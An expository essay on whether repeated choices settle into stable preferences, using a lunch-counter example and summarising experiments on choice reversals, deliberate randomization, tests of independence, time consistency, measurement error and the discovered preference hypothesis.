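# Do Repeated Choices Settle into Stable Preferences?

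## What it means to face the same choice again

Economists and decision theorists explain choices by preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. In standard theory this ranking is also stable, so an economist who knows what someone chose last month can predict what she will choose next month. Experimenters have tested this assumption by giving people the same choice repeatedly, and philosophers have asked whether a rational person's preferences need to be stable. An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly may settle on an answer, keep varying, or drift, and each outcome can have several causes.

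A person eats lunch every working day at a counter that serves soup and curry. Over four weeks, she visits twenty times and takes one dish each time.

### Orderings, menus and records

Her preference ordering is the ranking by which she would choose between the dishes. *Revealing preference discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2024) uses the usual technical definition. An ordering has to be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. It also has to be transitive, so if soup is at least as good as curry and curry is at least as good as salad, then soup is at least as good as salad. Trivially, every option must also be as good as itself. The ordering is strict if no two different options tie.

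A utility function assigns numbers to the dishes so that the preferred dish gets the higher number. If she prefers soup, it could assign 2 to soup and 1 to curry, or 100 to soup and 3 to curry, because only the order of the numbers matters here.

The menu is the set of options open to her on one occasion, in this case soup and curry. Her chronology of choices lists each menu and what she picks from it, in order. If A₁ is the menu on her first visit and a₁ is the dish she picks, the chronology is (A₁, a₁), (A₂, a₂), …, (A₂₀, a₂₀).

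Now suppose that her ordering is strict and stays the same on all twenty days. Then she takes the same dish every time. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences of soup and curry, a little over a million, and only two of them are consistent with a fixed strict ordering. The dates of her choices add no information about her ordering, so an observer could shuffle her receipts and lose nothing. Ferreira and Gravel prove that this holds for any collection of menus when one unchanging strict ordering produces all the picks.

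People often choose differently when they face the same choice again. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) analysed an experiment in which 142 people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice, about two weeks apart. Participants knew the prizes and the odds both times, yet on average they reversed slightly more than 29% of their choices. Earlier studies mostly found similar rates, between 20% and 30%, though the rate was close to 50% for some tasks. The group's preferences were much more stable than those of individuals. The more popular lottery changed in only 4 of the 91 pairs, and the two lotteries in each of those pairs had fairly similar expected values.

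A fixed ordering allows some variation in choice if it is not strict, meaning that it can include ties. A customer who ranks soup and curry equally can take either on any day without departing from her ranking. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) tested this idea in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*. They showed 308 people fifteen menus of money lotteries, five times each, and allowed that a person who switched between two lotteries might be indifferent between them. Even so, only about a quarter of the participants chose throughout as a fixed ordering requires, and about half of that quarter had at least one tie. Ties explain some of the variation, but they should not be used to explain all of it. As Dohmen and Gerasimou recall, Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that an analyst who treats every inconsistency as indifference will probably find indifference everywhere.

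### Four meanings of "settling"

When someone's choices have "settled", at least four things may have happened. Her picks may have stopped changing. Her choice probabilities may have stopped changing while her picks still vary. Her beliefs about the dishes may have stopped changing. Or she may have ended up choosing the dish that is best for her, meaning the one she would rank first if she knew both thoroughly.

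The other three are not signs that she has found what is best for her. For example, curry is the better lunch every day for three regulars at the counter (S stands for soup, C for curry, and each block is a working week).

| Customer | Twenty visits | What has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | CSSSS SSSSS SSSSS SSSSS | her picks |
| Tomas | SCSSC SSSCS SCSSS CSCSS | his choice probabilities |
| Ruth | SSSSC SSSSC SSSSC SSSSC | her beliefs |

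Ines tried the curry on her first visit, when the cook had burned it, and she has ordered soup on every visit since. Her choices are stable, but eating soup gives her no way to find out that she misjudged the curry.

Tomas chooses soup with probability 0.7 each day, whatever he ate the day before. He has soup on seven of his first ten visits and seven of the next ten. His choices show no trend, but he eats soup, the worse lunch, on fourteen of the twenty days.

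Ruth believes the curry is too salty for her blood pressure, so she allows herself one only on Fridays. In fact the cook uses hardly any salt, and she would do better to have curry every day. Her beliefs have not changed in twenty visits, although her choice changes twice a week.

*Preference Discovery* assumes that people learn their tastes through consumption, and infers that someone who has not fully discovered hers may make choices that fail to maximise her utility. An observer with only Ruth's receipts would have trouble noticing this. The receipts would show whether her picks had stopped changing, and a long run of them would give a fair estimate of the probability of each pick. To learn about her beliefs, the observer would have to ask her or infer them from something else. Saying that curry is best for her requires a standard from outside the record, and that standard presupposes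 a fact about what she would rank first. Not everyone accepts that there always is such a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a line of work in psychology according to which people construct their overall preferences when asked for them.

Tomas's choices form a stationary process, meaning that their statistical properties are the same at every date. The chance that he takes soup, soup and then curry on three successive visits is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 15%, whether the visits begin on day 3 or day 15. His picks are independent of one another, but stationarity does not require this. The choices of a customer who tends to repeat yesterday's dish can also be stationary, provided that the tendency stays the same.

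Drift is a lasting change over time in the probability of choosing an option from the same menu. If Tomas's probability of taking soup fell from 0.9 in January to 0.4 in June and stayed there, that would be drift. Ruth's probability of taking curry jumps from 0 to 1 every Friday and returns to 0 by Monday. Her picks are not stationary from day to day, but she does not drift either, because the change doesn't last.

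Suppose a customer chooses independently each time, taking soup with fixed probability p and curry otherwise. The chance of soup followed by curry is p(1 − p), and the chance of curry followed by soup is the same, so two choices should differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For Tomas that comes to 42%, so he could seem rather fickle to someone who saw him choose only twice.

Kovalenko and colleagues applied this formula to the lottery experiment. For p they used the share of participants who had picked the more popular lottery the first time, so they had no parameter to adjust. The formula matched the main pattern of reversals well but predicted too many, especially for pairs on which the group had split almost evenly. They attributed the excess to differences between people, and an extreme case shows how such differences could produce it. If half of the customers always take soup and the other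 half always take curry, then p is one half and the formula predicts that half of them will switch, but nobody does. A stable share in a group is therefore weak evidence about any one member's choice probabilities.

### Where a change can come from

Take a customer who has soup on her first ten visits and curry on the next ten. At least four histories fit her receipts.

The options may have changed. If a cook starts making the soup from powder on the eleventh day, a diner choosing between soup and another dish no longer faces the same pair of dishes, even though her receipt still lists "soup".

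Her beliefs may have changed. The soup is the same, but a colleague let her try a spoonful of curry, and it was much milder than she had expected. She had always wanted a mild, filling lunch. This is learning, in which beliefs about how good the options are change while tastes stay the same.

Her tastes may have changed. She knew what the curry was like and disliked the heat, but over some weeks she came to enjoy it. A taste change is a change in how much an agent values an outcome it already knows.

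Finally, the difference may lie in what she remembers. The dishes are the same, she has learned nothing new about either, and she likes each flavour as much as before. But she remembers having soup ten times in a row and would like something else.

We can tell these histories apart by asking what would bring her back to soup. If the options changed, she would return for the old recipe. If she learned something, she would return if somebody persuaded her that the mild spoonful was a fluke. If she is only tired of soup, she would return once she forgot the last ten lunches. None of these would bring her back if she has come to like the heat.

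An experience can change a person's tastes without changing her beliefs about a dish, so a taste change caused by experience is not always learning. Someone who gets food poisoning from a curry in another town may know for certain that the curry at her own counter is safe and still be unable to face it.

Theorists have modelled several of these routes separately. *Choice with Time* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2017) covers changing preferences, preferences that form by trial and error, and a bias towards the status quo that comes from the agent's own past choices. The status-quo bias has the opposite effect to boredom. Someone who has chosen soup ten times becomes more likely to choose it again, so memory doesn't always push people towards variety.

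Noise differs from all four. It is variation between repetitions without any change in the underlying preference, and a customer whose options, beliefs, tastes and memories stayed the same could still show it. Dohmen and Gerasimou list limited attention and deliberate randomising among the common explanations for varying answers, and neither requires the agent's ranking to have changed.

### When two occasions count as the same

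Testing whether repeated choices settle into stable preferences requires a rule for when a choice counts as repeated. A workable rule is that two occasions present the same choice when the available options, their descriptions and the stakes are all the same.

The menu has to match because an option that nobody takes can still affect what people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. It also describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both guests could choose differently without changing their minds about apples or tea. By the same reasoning, if the counter adds a salad on Wednesday, customers face a new choice that day, even if they would never order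 salad.

The description has to match because people respond to how options are presented. Salant and Rubinstein, whose work Ferreira and Gravel discuss, use the word "frame" for an observable feature of the situation that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still influences the choice. The order of the dishes on the board is an example. If the two dishes trade places and a customer switches to curry, it would be rash to conclude that she has come to like curry better.

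The stakes are what the agent stands to gain or lose. A higher price for curry changes them, and the customer's plans can too. A customer who has to run a race at two o'clock faces a different choice between soup and curry, even at the usual prices, because people value goods for what they can do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter.

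Dohmen and Gerasimou's lottery experiment almost fully meets the rule. Participants saw the same fifteen menus in every round, with the same picture for each lottery, and received no feedback during the rounds. At the end, the experimenters paid participants for one of the 75 decisions, drawn at random, so each decision was equally likely to determine the payment.

The rule does not account for memory. On her twentieth visit, the customer can look back on nineteen lunches she had not yet eaten on her first. Experimenters can reduce this difference but cannot be sure of removing it. Kovalenko and colleagues assume that participants had forgotten their first answers, which is plausible after two weeks and with the lotteries in reverse order. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, by contrast, all five rounds took place in one session, and the same menu could even appear twice in a row.

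An agent who remembers earlier choices may not be facing the same choice again. For some agents, the history seems to be part of what they are choosing. The agent in *A Taste for Variety* (2024), for example, gains or loses utility from making the same choice very often. For that agent, a twentieth soup is a different option from a first, and taken far enough, this reasoning leads to the argument that no choice is ever repeated. For other agents, it seems more natural to say that the options are the same and only the chooser's past is longer. The working rule provisionally counts the twentieth lunch as the same choice as the first.

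## Telling random variation from a change in preference

A customer orders soup on Monday and curry on Tuesday. Noise, learning or a new taste could explain the switch, and one reversal does little to show which it was. A longer record helps more, but how much depends on what the noise consists of. Economists and psychologists have at least four accounts of how a person's choices can vary without any lasting change in the person.

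### Four sources of noise

Tomas takes soup on 70% of days, at random. Perhaps he always prefers soup and makes mistakes. He might make them in execution, by pointing at the wrong tray, and in the simplest model such slips are equally likely whatever the dishes are. Or he might make them in valuation, by misjudging how much he would enjoy each dish. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, represent this kind of mistake with the drift diffusion model from psychology. In that model the chooser keeps a running tally X of evidence for soup over curry, which starts at zero and changes at each instant t:

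X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(soup) − u(curry)) + ε(t)

Here u is the value of each dish, α is a number between 0 and 1, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance one. The chooser takes soup when the tally reaches a threshold b and curry when it reaches −b. Write m for α(u(soup) − u(curry)), the average push towards soup. In the continuous-time version of the model, the probability of soup is 1/(1 + e^(−2mb)). With m = 0.1 and b = 4.24, this is 70%, the same as for Tomas. The probability rises to 84% if the difference in value doubles and falls to 50% if the dishes are equally good. The model therefore predicts more reversals and longer deliberation when the options are close in value.

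Tomas could also be making no mistakes. In random utility models, a person always chooses what he likes best at the moment, but his preferences at that moment are drawn at random. Let μ be the probability distribution over the utility functions he might have on a given day. Then he chooses soup with probability μ({u : u(soup) > u(curry)}), the chance that his utility function that day ranks soup above curry. Economists usually take the draw to represent mood, information or social setting. Every utility function he might draw ranks more money above less, so he never chooses a lottery that is plainly worse than the alternative.

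Indifference is a simpler explanation. If Tomas varies because he is indifferent between soup and curry, he should stop as soon as one becomes slightly better, such as when the soup comes with a free bread roll. Exact ties are also a coincidence, so if this explanation is right, people should rarely vary.

Finally, Tomas may vary on purpose. Suppose he cannot decide whether to judge lunch by health or by taste. Soup scores 6 for health and 3 for taste, and curry scores 1 for health and 8 for taste. He is cautious and values each option at its lower score, so soup is worth 3 to him and curry 1. If he takes soup with probability 0.7, his expected score is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 for health and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5 for taste, so the mixture is worth 4.5 to him, more than either dish. This simplifies Agranov and Ortoleva's model of deliberate randomization. In their version, the agent has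 a set of utility functions over money. For each function, she finds the sure amount that is as good as the lottery, and she values the lottery at the smallest of these amounts.

Any of the four accounts could explain Tomas's receipts. We need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how he chooses when one option is clearly worse, or when someone asks him the same question again within a minute.

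### Three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva collected this evidence from 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students chose between ten pairs of lotteries, each of which paid a number of tokens that depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In three pairs, one lottery paid at least as much as the other on every face and more on some. In three others, one lottery was clearly better but did not pay more on every face, such as a sure 85 tokens against 12, 14, 16 or 96. The remaining four pairs were hard choices, such as 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, against 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

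In the first part, the students chose between each pair of lotteries four times, with the repetitions spaced well apart, and were not told that the questions would repeat. On one of the four occasions, they could also pay one token to have the computer flip a coin between the lotteries. In a later part, they answered seven of the ten questions three times in a row, and this time they were told about the repetition in the instructions.

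The accounts predict different results for these tests, but two of the predictions each need an extra assumption. One is that a mood lasts at least a minute, and the other is that someone who has just weighed up two lotteries does not weigh them up afresh a few seconds later.

| Account | Takes a plainly worse lottery | Varies three times in a row | Pays for a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of the hand | sometimes | sometimes | only by a slip |
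| Noisy valuation | sometimes | no | possibly |
| Utility drawn at random | never | no | never |
| Indifference | never | possibly | never |
| Deliberate randomization | never | yes | possibly |

In the version of random utility that Agranov and Ortoleva test, a person's utility function is drawn at random, and she maximises expected utility once she faces the question. She never pays to flip a fair coin between two lotteries, because the flip's expected utility is the average of the lotteries' utilities, which cannot exceed the larger of the two, and the fee lowers it further.

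When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all of this variation occurred on the hard questions, and nobody took the plainly worse lottery when the repetitions came in a row. Of the 80 students, 49 varied their answers under both kinds of repetition but never on the questions with a plainly worse lottery, which fits only deliberate randomization. Another 18 varied only when the repetitions were far apart, as noisy valuation and random utility both predict, and five never varied. The coin was chosen at least once by 29% of the students, again mainly on hard questions.

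Indifference explains this variation poorly. On one hard question, where the lotteries differed in expected value by 7.25 tokens, 39% of the students varied their choices across the distant repetitions. On another question, the difference was only half a token, but one lottery was plainly worse and 6% varied. This comparison is also hard to reconcile with any model in which reversals depend mainly on how close the options are in value. Differences in expected utility, which Agranov and Ortoleva estimated from each student's attitude to risk, did not explain the variation either.

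The students' own explanations support this. Two assistants coded the answers to a final questionnaire. They agreed on 52 of the students who had varied their answers to questions repeated in a row, and 41 of these wrote that they had done so deliberately. Six had changed their minds and one was indifferent. The questionnaire carried no reward for accuracy, and people can invent reasons afterwards, but the response times are harder to dismiss. When hard questions were repeated in a row, students took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and two over each of the next. Two seconds is about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they do not seem to have thought the question through again.

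This is fairly strong evidence of deliberate randomization, assuming that tastes don't change within a minute. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that they cannot rule out a random utility model in which a new shock arrives with each consecutive question. Some students may also have taken the announcement of three repetitions as a hint to vary their answers. However, the behaviour persisted at higher stakes. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered one of the hard questions three times for ten times as much money, half of them varied their answers.

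In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the finding and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained the variation. People randomized more when conspicuous features of the lotteries conflicted, such as the probabilities of their extreme outcomes. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) also cites Dwenger and colleagues' evidence from outside the laboratory. Applicants to German universities must submit several rankings of the places they want. According to Agranov and Ortoleva, only one of the rankings counts, and a significant fraction of applicants submit inconsistent ones even when they have no strategic reason to.

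Agranov and Ortoleva paid for a single decision, drawn at random from the two parts. If the draw fell on a question where a student had chosen the safer lottery twice and the riskier one once, she had a two-in-three chance of getting the safer one, so varying her answers was a way to hedge. A customer at the lunch counter who orders soup twice and curry once, however, eats all three lunches. She might have the same reasons for mixing as the student, but she might also just be tired of soup.

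### Agreement and the gap between visits

If two independent picks each have probability p of being soup, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p) and agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For Tomas, the probability that they agree is 58%.

The order of the picks contains much more information than their overall frequency. Suppose one customer has ten soups and then ten curries, while another alternates between the two for twenty visits. Both have soup half the time, but the first repeats the previous choice on 18 of the 19 visits after the first, and the second never does. If each had chosen by tossing a fair coin, we would expect repeats on about half of those visits. The chance of 18 or more repeats would be 20 in 2¹⁹, or about 1 in 26,000, and the chance of none would be 1 in 2¹⁹, or about 1 in 524,000.

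This suggests a test. Let p_t be the probability of soup on visit t. If picks are independent, visits t and t + k agree with probability

p_t × p_{t+k} + (1 − p_t)(1 − p_{t+k}).

When p is the same on every visit, the probability that Tomas's choices on two visits match is p² + (1 − p)², whatever the gap k between them. His choices should match as often three months apart as one night apart. An observer can therefore sort pairs of visits by gap and check whether the rate of matching changes with it.

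Suppose the probability of choosing one of two options is 0.9 throughout January and 0.4 throughout June. Choices on two January visits match 82% of the time and choices on two June visits match 52% of the time, an average of 67%. Choices on a January visit and a June visit match only 42% of the time. The difference of 25 percentage points is the square of the change in probability, 0.5². In general, if the probability moves from a to b, average agreement within the periods exceeds agreement between them by (a − b)². Small drifts are therefore very hard to see, since a change from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers agreement by only one percentage point.

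Agreement that varies with the gap between visits is evidence against independent draws with fixed probabilities, but it need not mean that preferences have changed. Ruth, who has curry only on Fridays, chooses the same dish on 12 of 19 pairs of consecutive visits and on all 15 pairs of visits a working week apart. Habit is harder to tell from drift. Suppose a customer choosing between two dishes repeats her previous choice with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. Her agreement is 80% at a gap of one visit, 68% at two and 61% at three, and it approaches 50% as the gap grows. This could look like drift, although her choices form a stationary process. The best way to tell the two apart is to check whether agreement levels off after a week or two, as hers does, or keeps falling, as it does under continuing drift, but this requires many more than twenty lunches.

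### The dispute over independence

Psychologists have argued at length about whether real choices pass such a test, because a well-known result depends on it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober repeated a 1969 experiment by Tversky in which people had seemed to choose in circles, taking a over b, b over c and c over a. They asked 18 people to choose between gambles, with each pair coming up 20 times among many others. In their model, each person has a probability distribution over rankings without ties and draws a ranking on each trial. If P_ab is the probability of choosing a over b, the model requires

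P_ab + P_bc − P_ac ≤ 1

for any three options. The data mostly satisfied this, and Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober concluded that people's preferences were transitive after all. To estimate the probabilities, however, they treated a person's repeated answers as independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Birnbaum, a psychologist, objected in 2011 that this could lead to the wrong conclusion. For example, a customer might prefer soup to curry, curry to salad and salad to soup on half of her days, and have the reverse preferences on the other half. Her preferences form a circle every day, but she chooses each dish over each other dish half the time. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and she passes easily. Her picks from any one pair may also look like independent coin tosses. An observer can detect the circle only by comparing her answers across all three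 pairs on the same day.

*A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (Birnbaum, 2012) tests whether a person's repeated choices are independent draws with fixed probabilities. For any two repetitions of the whole set of ten pairs, Birnbaum counted the choices a person had reversed. If draws are independent and probabilities fixed, these counts should vary only by chance and should not grow with the distance between repetitions. To estimate the chance variation, he used a computer to shuffle the order of each person's answers to each pair 100,000 times. Eight of the 18 people differed significantly from the shuffled results, either because their counts varied too much or because the counts depended on distance. He expected about one person to do so by chance on each measure. In the clearest case, a participant's first few repetitions resembled one another and differed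 from most of the later ones. None of the 100,000 shuffles produced as much variation as this person's actual answers.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), a group that included Regenwetter, defended the original analysis in *Reply*. They used Smith and Batchelder's existing test, which counts how often a person's choice reverses between one presentation of a pair of gambles and the next. Twenty presentations give 19 opportunities for a reversal, so if the probability of choosing one of the gambles is fixed at θ, the expected number of reversals is 19 × 2θ(1 − θ), or 38θ(1 − θ). Across 540 tests, they found 17 significant departures, about 3%, which is no more than chance would produce. They also objected that Birnbaum's method gave unreliable significance levels in simulations, and that he had analysed only a third of the data. His results did not replicate within the same people on the other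 two thirds.

The failure to replicate is a serious problem for Birnbaum, but the 540 tests are weaker evidence than they seem. If the customer's probability of choosing soup falls from 0.9 to 0.4 halfway through twenty visits, she will average about 6.5 reversals between neighbouring visits. A customer with a constant probability of 0.65 would average about 8.6, with a standard error of a little over 2. A test on neighbouring choices would therefore usually miss even this large a change, because all but one of the pairs of neighbouring visits fall within the same period. Birnbaum's comparison of distant repetitions is better suited to finding drift, if its significance levels can be trusted.

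In his reply, *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum noted that his critics had conceded a central point, that methods using only choice proportions misdiagnose his hypothetical cases. How often real people resemble those cases remains in dispute. At least one of the 18 participants probably changed preferences during the session, but twenty repetitions may be too few to tell whether the others did.

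### Weeks apart

Over longer periods, most of the evidence concerns choices between money sooner and more money later. Economists describe such preferences with three properties, and Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, measured all three in the same people. He asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia how much they would need to receive to wait a week for $100. They answered three versions of the question.

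| Question | Date of answer | Sooner payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | week 0 | week 0 | week 1 |
| B | week 0 | week 4 | week 5 |
| C | week 4 | week 4 | week 5 |

Stationarity means that a student's ranking of two dated payments depends on the amounts and the delay between them, not on how far off they are, so A and B get the same answer. Time invariance means that the payments' distance from the day of the decision affects her ranking but the calendar date does not, so A and C get the same answer. Time consistency means that her ranking of two payments on fixed dates does not change as the dates approach, so B and C get the same answer.

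Any two of these properties imply the third. This holds for the three answers because if A equals B and A equals C, then B equals C. Halevy proves it for preferences in general. To see why, suppose that in week 0 a student is indifferent between $100 in week 4 and $105 in week 5. Time invariance implies that in week 4 she is indifferent between $100 in week 8 and $105 in week 9, because the delays are the same. Stationarity implies that in week 4 she is also indifferent between $100 in week 4 and $105 in week 5. This matches her preference in week 0, so she is time consistent. The other two cases work the same way.

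This "stationarity" differs from the stationarity of a choice process such as Tomas's. Time invariance is the property of time preference closest to the latter, because it concerns whether a person answers the same question the same way later. A student can have stationary time preferences on every day and still become more impatient from month to month.

In the main experiment, 64 of 117 students gave a different answer when asked the same question four weeks later. If a one-dollar difference counts as no change, the number falls to 50. Halevy ran a second experiment with 59 students and a five-week gap, and the results were similar.

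| Answers that match exactly | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 41 | 22 |
| only A and B | 25 | 12 |
| only A and C | 12 | 6 |
| only B and C | 15 | 3 |
| none | 24 | 16 |

The averages hide much of this. In the main experiment, 51 of the 117 students gave different answers to questions A and B. On average, though, all 117 students wanted $103.68 in question A and $104.21 in question B, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

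If students' answers varied only because each student added an independent random error to one fixed threshold every time, the three possible matches should be equally common among students with exactly two matching answers. Over both experiments, A and B, which students answered on the same day, matched in 37 cases, while A and C matched in 18 and B and C in 18. This is much like agreement that declines with the gap between visits, and it suggests that something held steady within a session and changed between sessions. It might have been patience or how much cash the student had. It might also have been memory, since a student who has just written $104 may well write it again.

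Halevy favours students' need for cash as part of the explanation. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of the two occasions, as someone short of money would, but only four did so on both.

A field experiment in rural Nigeria tested this idea with better data on people's finances. In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart asked 240 people to divide ten vouchers between an earlier and a later date, with later vouchers usually worth more. They did this once for "tomorrow" and "in one month", and once for dates two and three months away. Two months later, they could revise the second choice. About 43% of participants violated stationarity and about 44% violated time consistency, but only 24% violated both. Economists often take either violation as a sign of hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to discount at a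 higher rate when payments are near. Only 10% violated both in the direction hyperbolic discounting predicts.

Thirty participants had little access to informal credit and had lost more than 80% of their household's financial wealth between the two rounds. Of these, 47% did not violate stationarity but became less patient as the dates approached, compared with 18% of everyone else. Because their circumstances had changed, it would be a mistake to read their choices as a change in how much they valued the future.

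Janssens and colleagues also checked whether noise alone could produce their results. They simulated people with constant finances who choose each allocation with a probability that rises with its utility. In such data, the two violations tend to occur together, because the answer to the distant question enters both comparisons. Someone who happens to answer that question too patiently will seem impatient in both. The simulated correlation between violations in this direction was between 0.37 and 0.88, depending on the assumptions, while the correlation in the real data was 0.13. The simulation does not fit closely in other respects either, since some versions had more than 80% of people violating each property. For the comparison over time, the researchers showed participants their earlier allocation before asking whether they wanted to change it, which probably made some people look more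 consistent.

Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, has a more basic objection to Halevy's framework. Suppose you like wine now and then but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so you would like some today. You also know that you will have wine in nine days, so you would rather not have any in ten. These preferences are not stationary. When the tenth day comes, you do not want wine "today", although you did at the start, so you violate time invariance as well. Yet you never disagree with your earlier self about what to drink on day ten. Schwarz argues that your basic preferences have not changed, and that time invariance seems to fail only because its definition ignores what comes before and after.

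He seems to be right about wine, and the point applies equally to lunch. Halevy's proof still holds, but a violation of time invariance does not by itself show that tastes have changed. The objection also extends to payments of money, though it may seem less pressing there because people rarely tire of money. A student who has just paid her rent and a farmer waiting for the harvest are also choosing in a context that the definition leaves out.

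### Measurement error in retests

Researchers who follow people over longer periods often report a retest correlation, which measures how well people's scores at one date predict their scores at another. A low correlation may mean that preferences changed or that the researchers measured them badly.

Suppose that each observed score is a true preference plus an error, and that the errors are unrelated to the preferences and to each other. Let true preferences have a variance of 6 across people at both dates, and let the errors have a variance of 4. The observed scores then have a variance of 10, of which 60% reflects real differences between people. This share is the reliability of the measure. Errors add nothing to the covariance between the two dates, so if that covariance is 4, the observed correlation is 4/10 = 0.4 while the true correlation is 4/6, or about 0.67. In general,

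true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability at the first date × reliability at the second).

With a reliability of 0.6 at both dates, people whose preferences never changed would show a correlation of only 0.6 between the dates. Correcting for this requires an accurate estimate of reliability. If researchers estimate it by asking the same question twice in one session, some people will remember their first answer. The measure will then seem more reliable than it is, and the corrected correlation will be too low. Correlations also don't reflect changes that everyone shares. If all customers came to want exactly one dollar more for waiting a week, the retest correlation would not fall.

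Janssens and colleagues discuss two studies that reach very different conclusions. Meier and Sprenger, who paid people for their choices, found that random noise could explain all the instability they observed in time preferences. Krupka and Stephens used hypothetical choices from a period of high inflation and found that people's discount rates moved with inflation and household income. Noise cannot easily explain that pattern, but changes in people's circumstances can, even if their tastes stayed the same.

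Measurement error is largest when researchers observe only one choice at each date. Suppose that customers at the counter choose soup over curry with an average probability of 0.7, that this probability varies between customers with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that no customer's probability changes. If soup is coded as 1 and curry as 0, the variance of a single choice is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The covariance between a customer's choices on two days is the variance of the probabilities, 0.2² = 0.04. The retest correlation is therefore 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, which would make preferences look very unstable even though none had changed. If researchers averaged twenty lunches at each date, the correlation would be about 0.82.

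## Does practice uncover a preference that was already there?

If noise explains much of the instability in people's choices, reducing it should reveal a steadier preference, and practice may do this. The economist Charles Plott developed this idea into the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He proposed that people have coherent preferences but do not always reveal them in their decisions. In Plott's account, as Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025) describe it in *Experimental methods*, people's choices in an unfamiliar task are at first "myopic" and unstable, and become more stable with incentives and feedback. According to Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott thought that people with enough incentive and experience arrive at "considered choices", which reflect stable underlying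 preferences.

A new customer at the lunch counter might order curry, soup, soup, curry and soup in her first week, while she is still getting used to the menu and hurrying because of the queue behind her. By her fourth week, she has soup every day. If Plott is right, she preferred soup from the first day and needed practice to choose it consistently. But she may have had no preference when she arrived and settled on soup during the month because it saved her from having to decide, which would produce the same record of orders.

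Put as an argument, the hypothesis runs as follows:

1. A person has a stable preference before she practises.
2. Practice, incentives and feedback remove the errors that hide it.
3. Therefore, her late choices reveal it.

Experimenters can test whether practice removes errors by counting how often people repeat their choices. It is harder to test whether the preference existed beforehand, because the only choices from that time are the early ones, which the hypothesis treats as unreliable. The hypothesis also rests on the unstated assumption that practice only removes errors. If the new customer makes up a rule while she practises, or comes to like soup more, her late choices will be stable but won't show what she preferred on the first day.

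Economists care about this partly because it bears on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The theory values a lottery at the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Experimenters have found many violations. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, point out that Plott's hypothesis appears to protect the theory from this evidence. A defender can always reply that the participants had too little opportunity or incentive to find out which choices suited them best.

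### Does the noise fall?

Suppose a customer always prefers soup but takes curry by mistake with probability 20% on her first visit, 15% on her second, 10% on her third and 5% on her fourth. If the mistakes are independent, her first two choices match with probability 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71%, and her last two with probability 86%. Matches become more likely with practice, but the gap between visits has no effect of its own. Her first choice matches her fourth 77% of the time, more often than it matches her second, because she is less likely to make a mistake on the fourth visit. Models that combine a stable preference with random mistakes in this way are called true-and-error models.

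Hey (2001) looked for such a fall in noise in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*. He gave people the same choices between gambles five times, in a new random order each time, and hoped that one theory of risky choice would be clearly the best once the noise had fallen. This seems to have happened for some participants, but for others the noise stayed high and their underlying preferences remained hard to identify. On average, people made the same choice in consecutive rounds 89.8% of the time.

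The participants whose choices stayed noisy fit poorly with Plott's view, but they do not refute it. Five rounds may have been too few for them. They may also have varied their answers on purpose, as many of Agranov and Ortoleva's students apparently did, in which case practice had no error to remove. Or they may have had no settled preference to discover.

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, suspected that some of the apparent noise came from the order of the questions. A £3 prize could look large after several poor gambles and small after several good ones, so shuffling the questions might change people's answers. In their first experiment, participants chose between the same 50 pairs of gambles four times, alternating between two fixed orders. They received no feedback, and at the end the experimenters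 played out one of their chosen gambles for money. The experimenters excluded 11 people who seemed to be answering at random, based on three pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. When any two rounds were compared, the other 155 gave the same answer 80.7% of the time on average.

The second experiment used a more varied set of gambles and many more repetitions. Its 28 analysed participants answered 72 usable questions twelve times, in three sessions on different days of one week. When two rounds were compared, participants had given the same answer to a question 76.0% of the time. This rate was lower than the first group's, but the extra practice probably wasn't the cause. Twelve rounds allow 66 comparisons instead of six, and many of these are between rounds far apart.

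The order of the questions did not matter, as people were no more likely to repeat an answer when the same questions had come before it. Agreement between rounds did rise with experience in both experiments. In the first experiment, most of the increase came early, so answers in the second and third rounds already agreed noticeably more than those in the first and second. In the second experiment, agreement kept rising, although not steadily. Participants had a reason to choose carefully from the first question, so the increase was probably due to repetition rather than the introduction of incentives.

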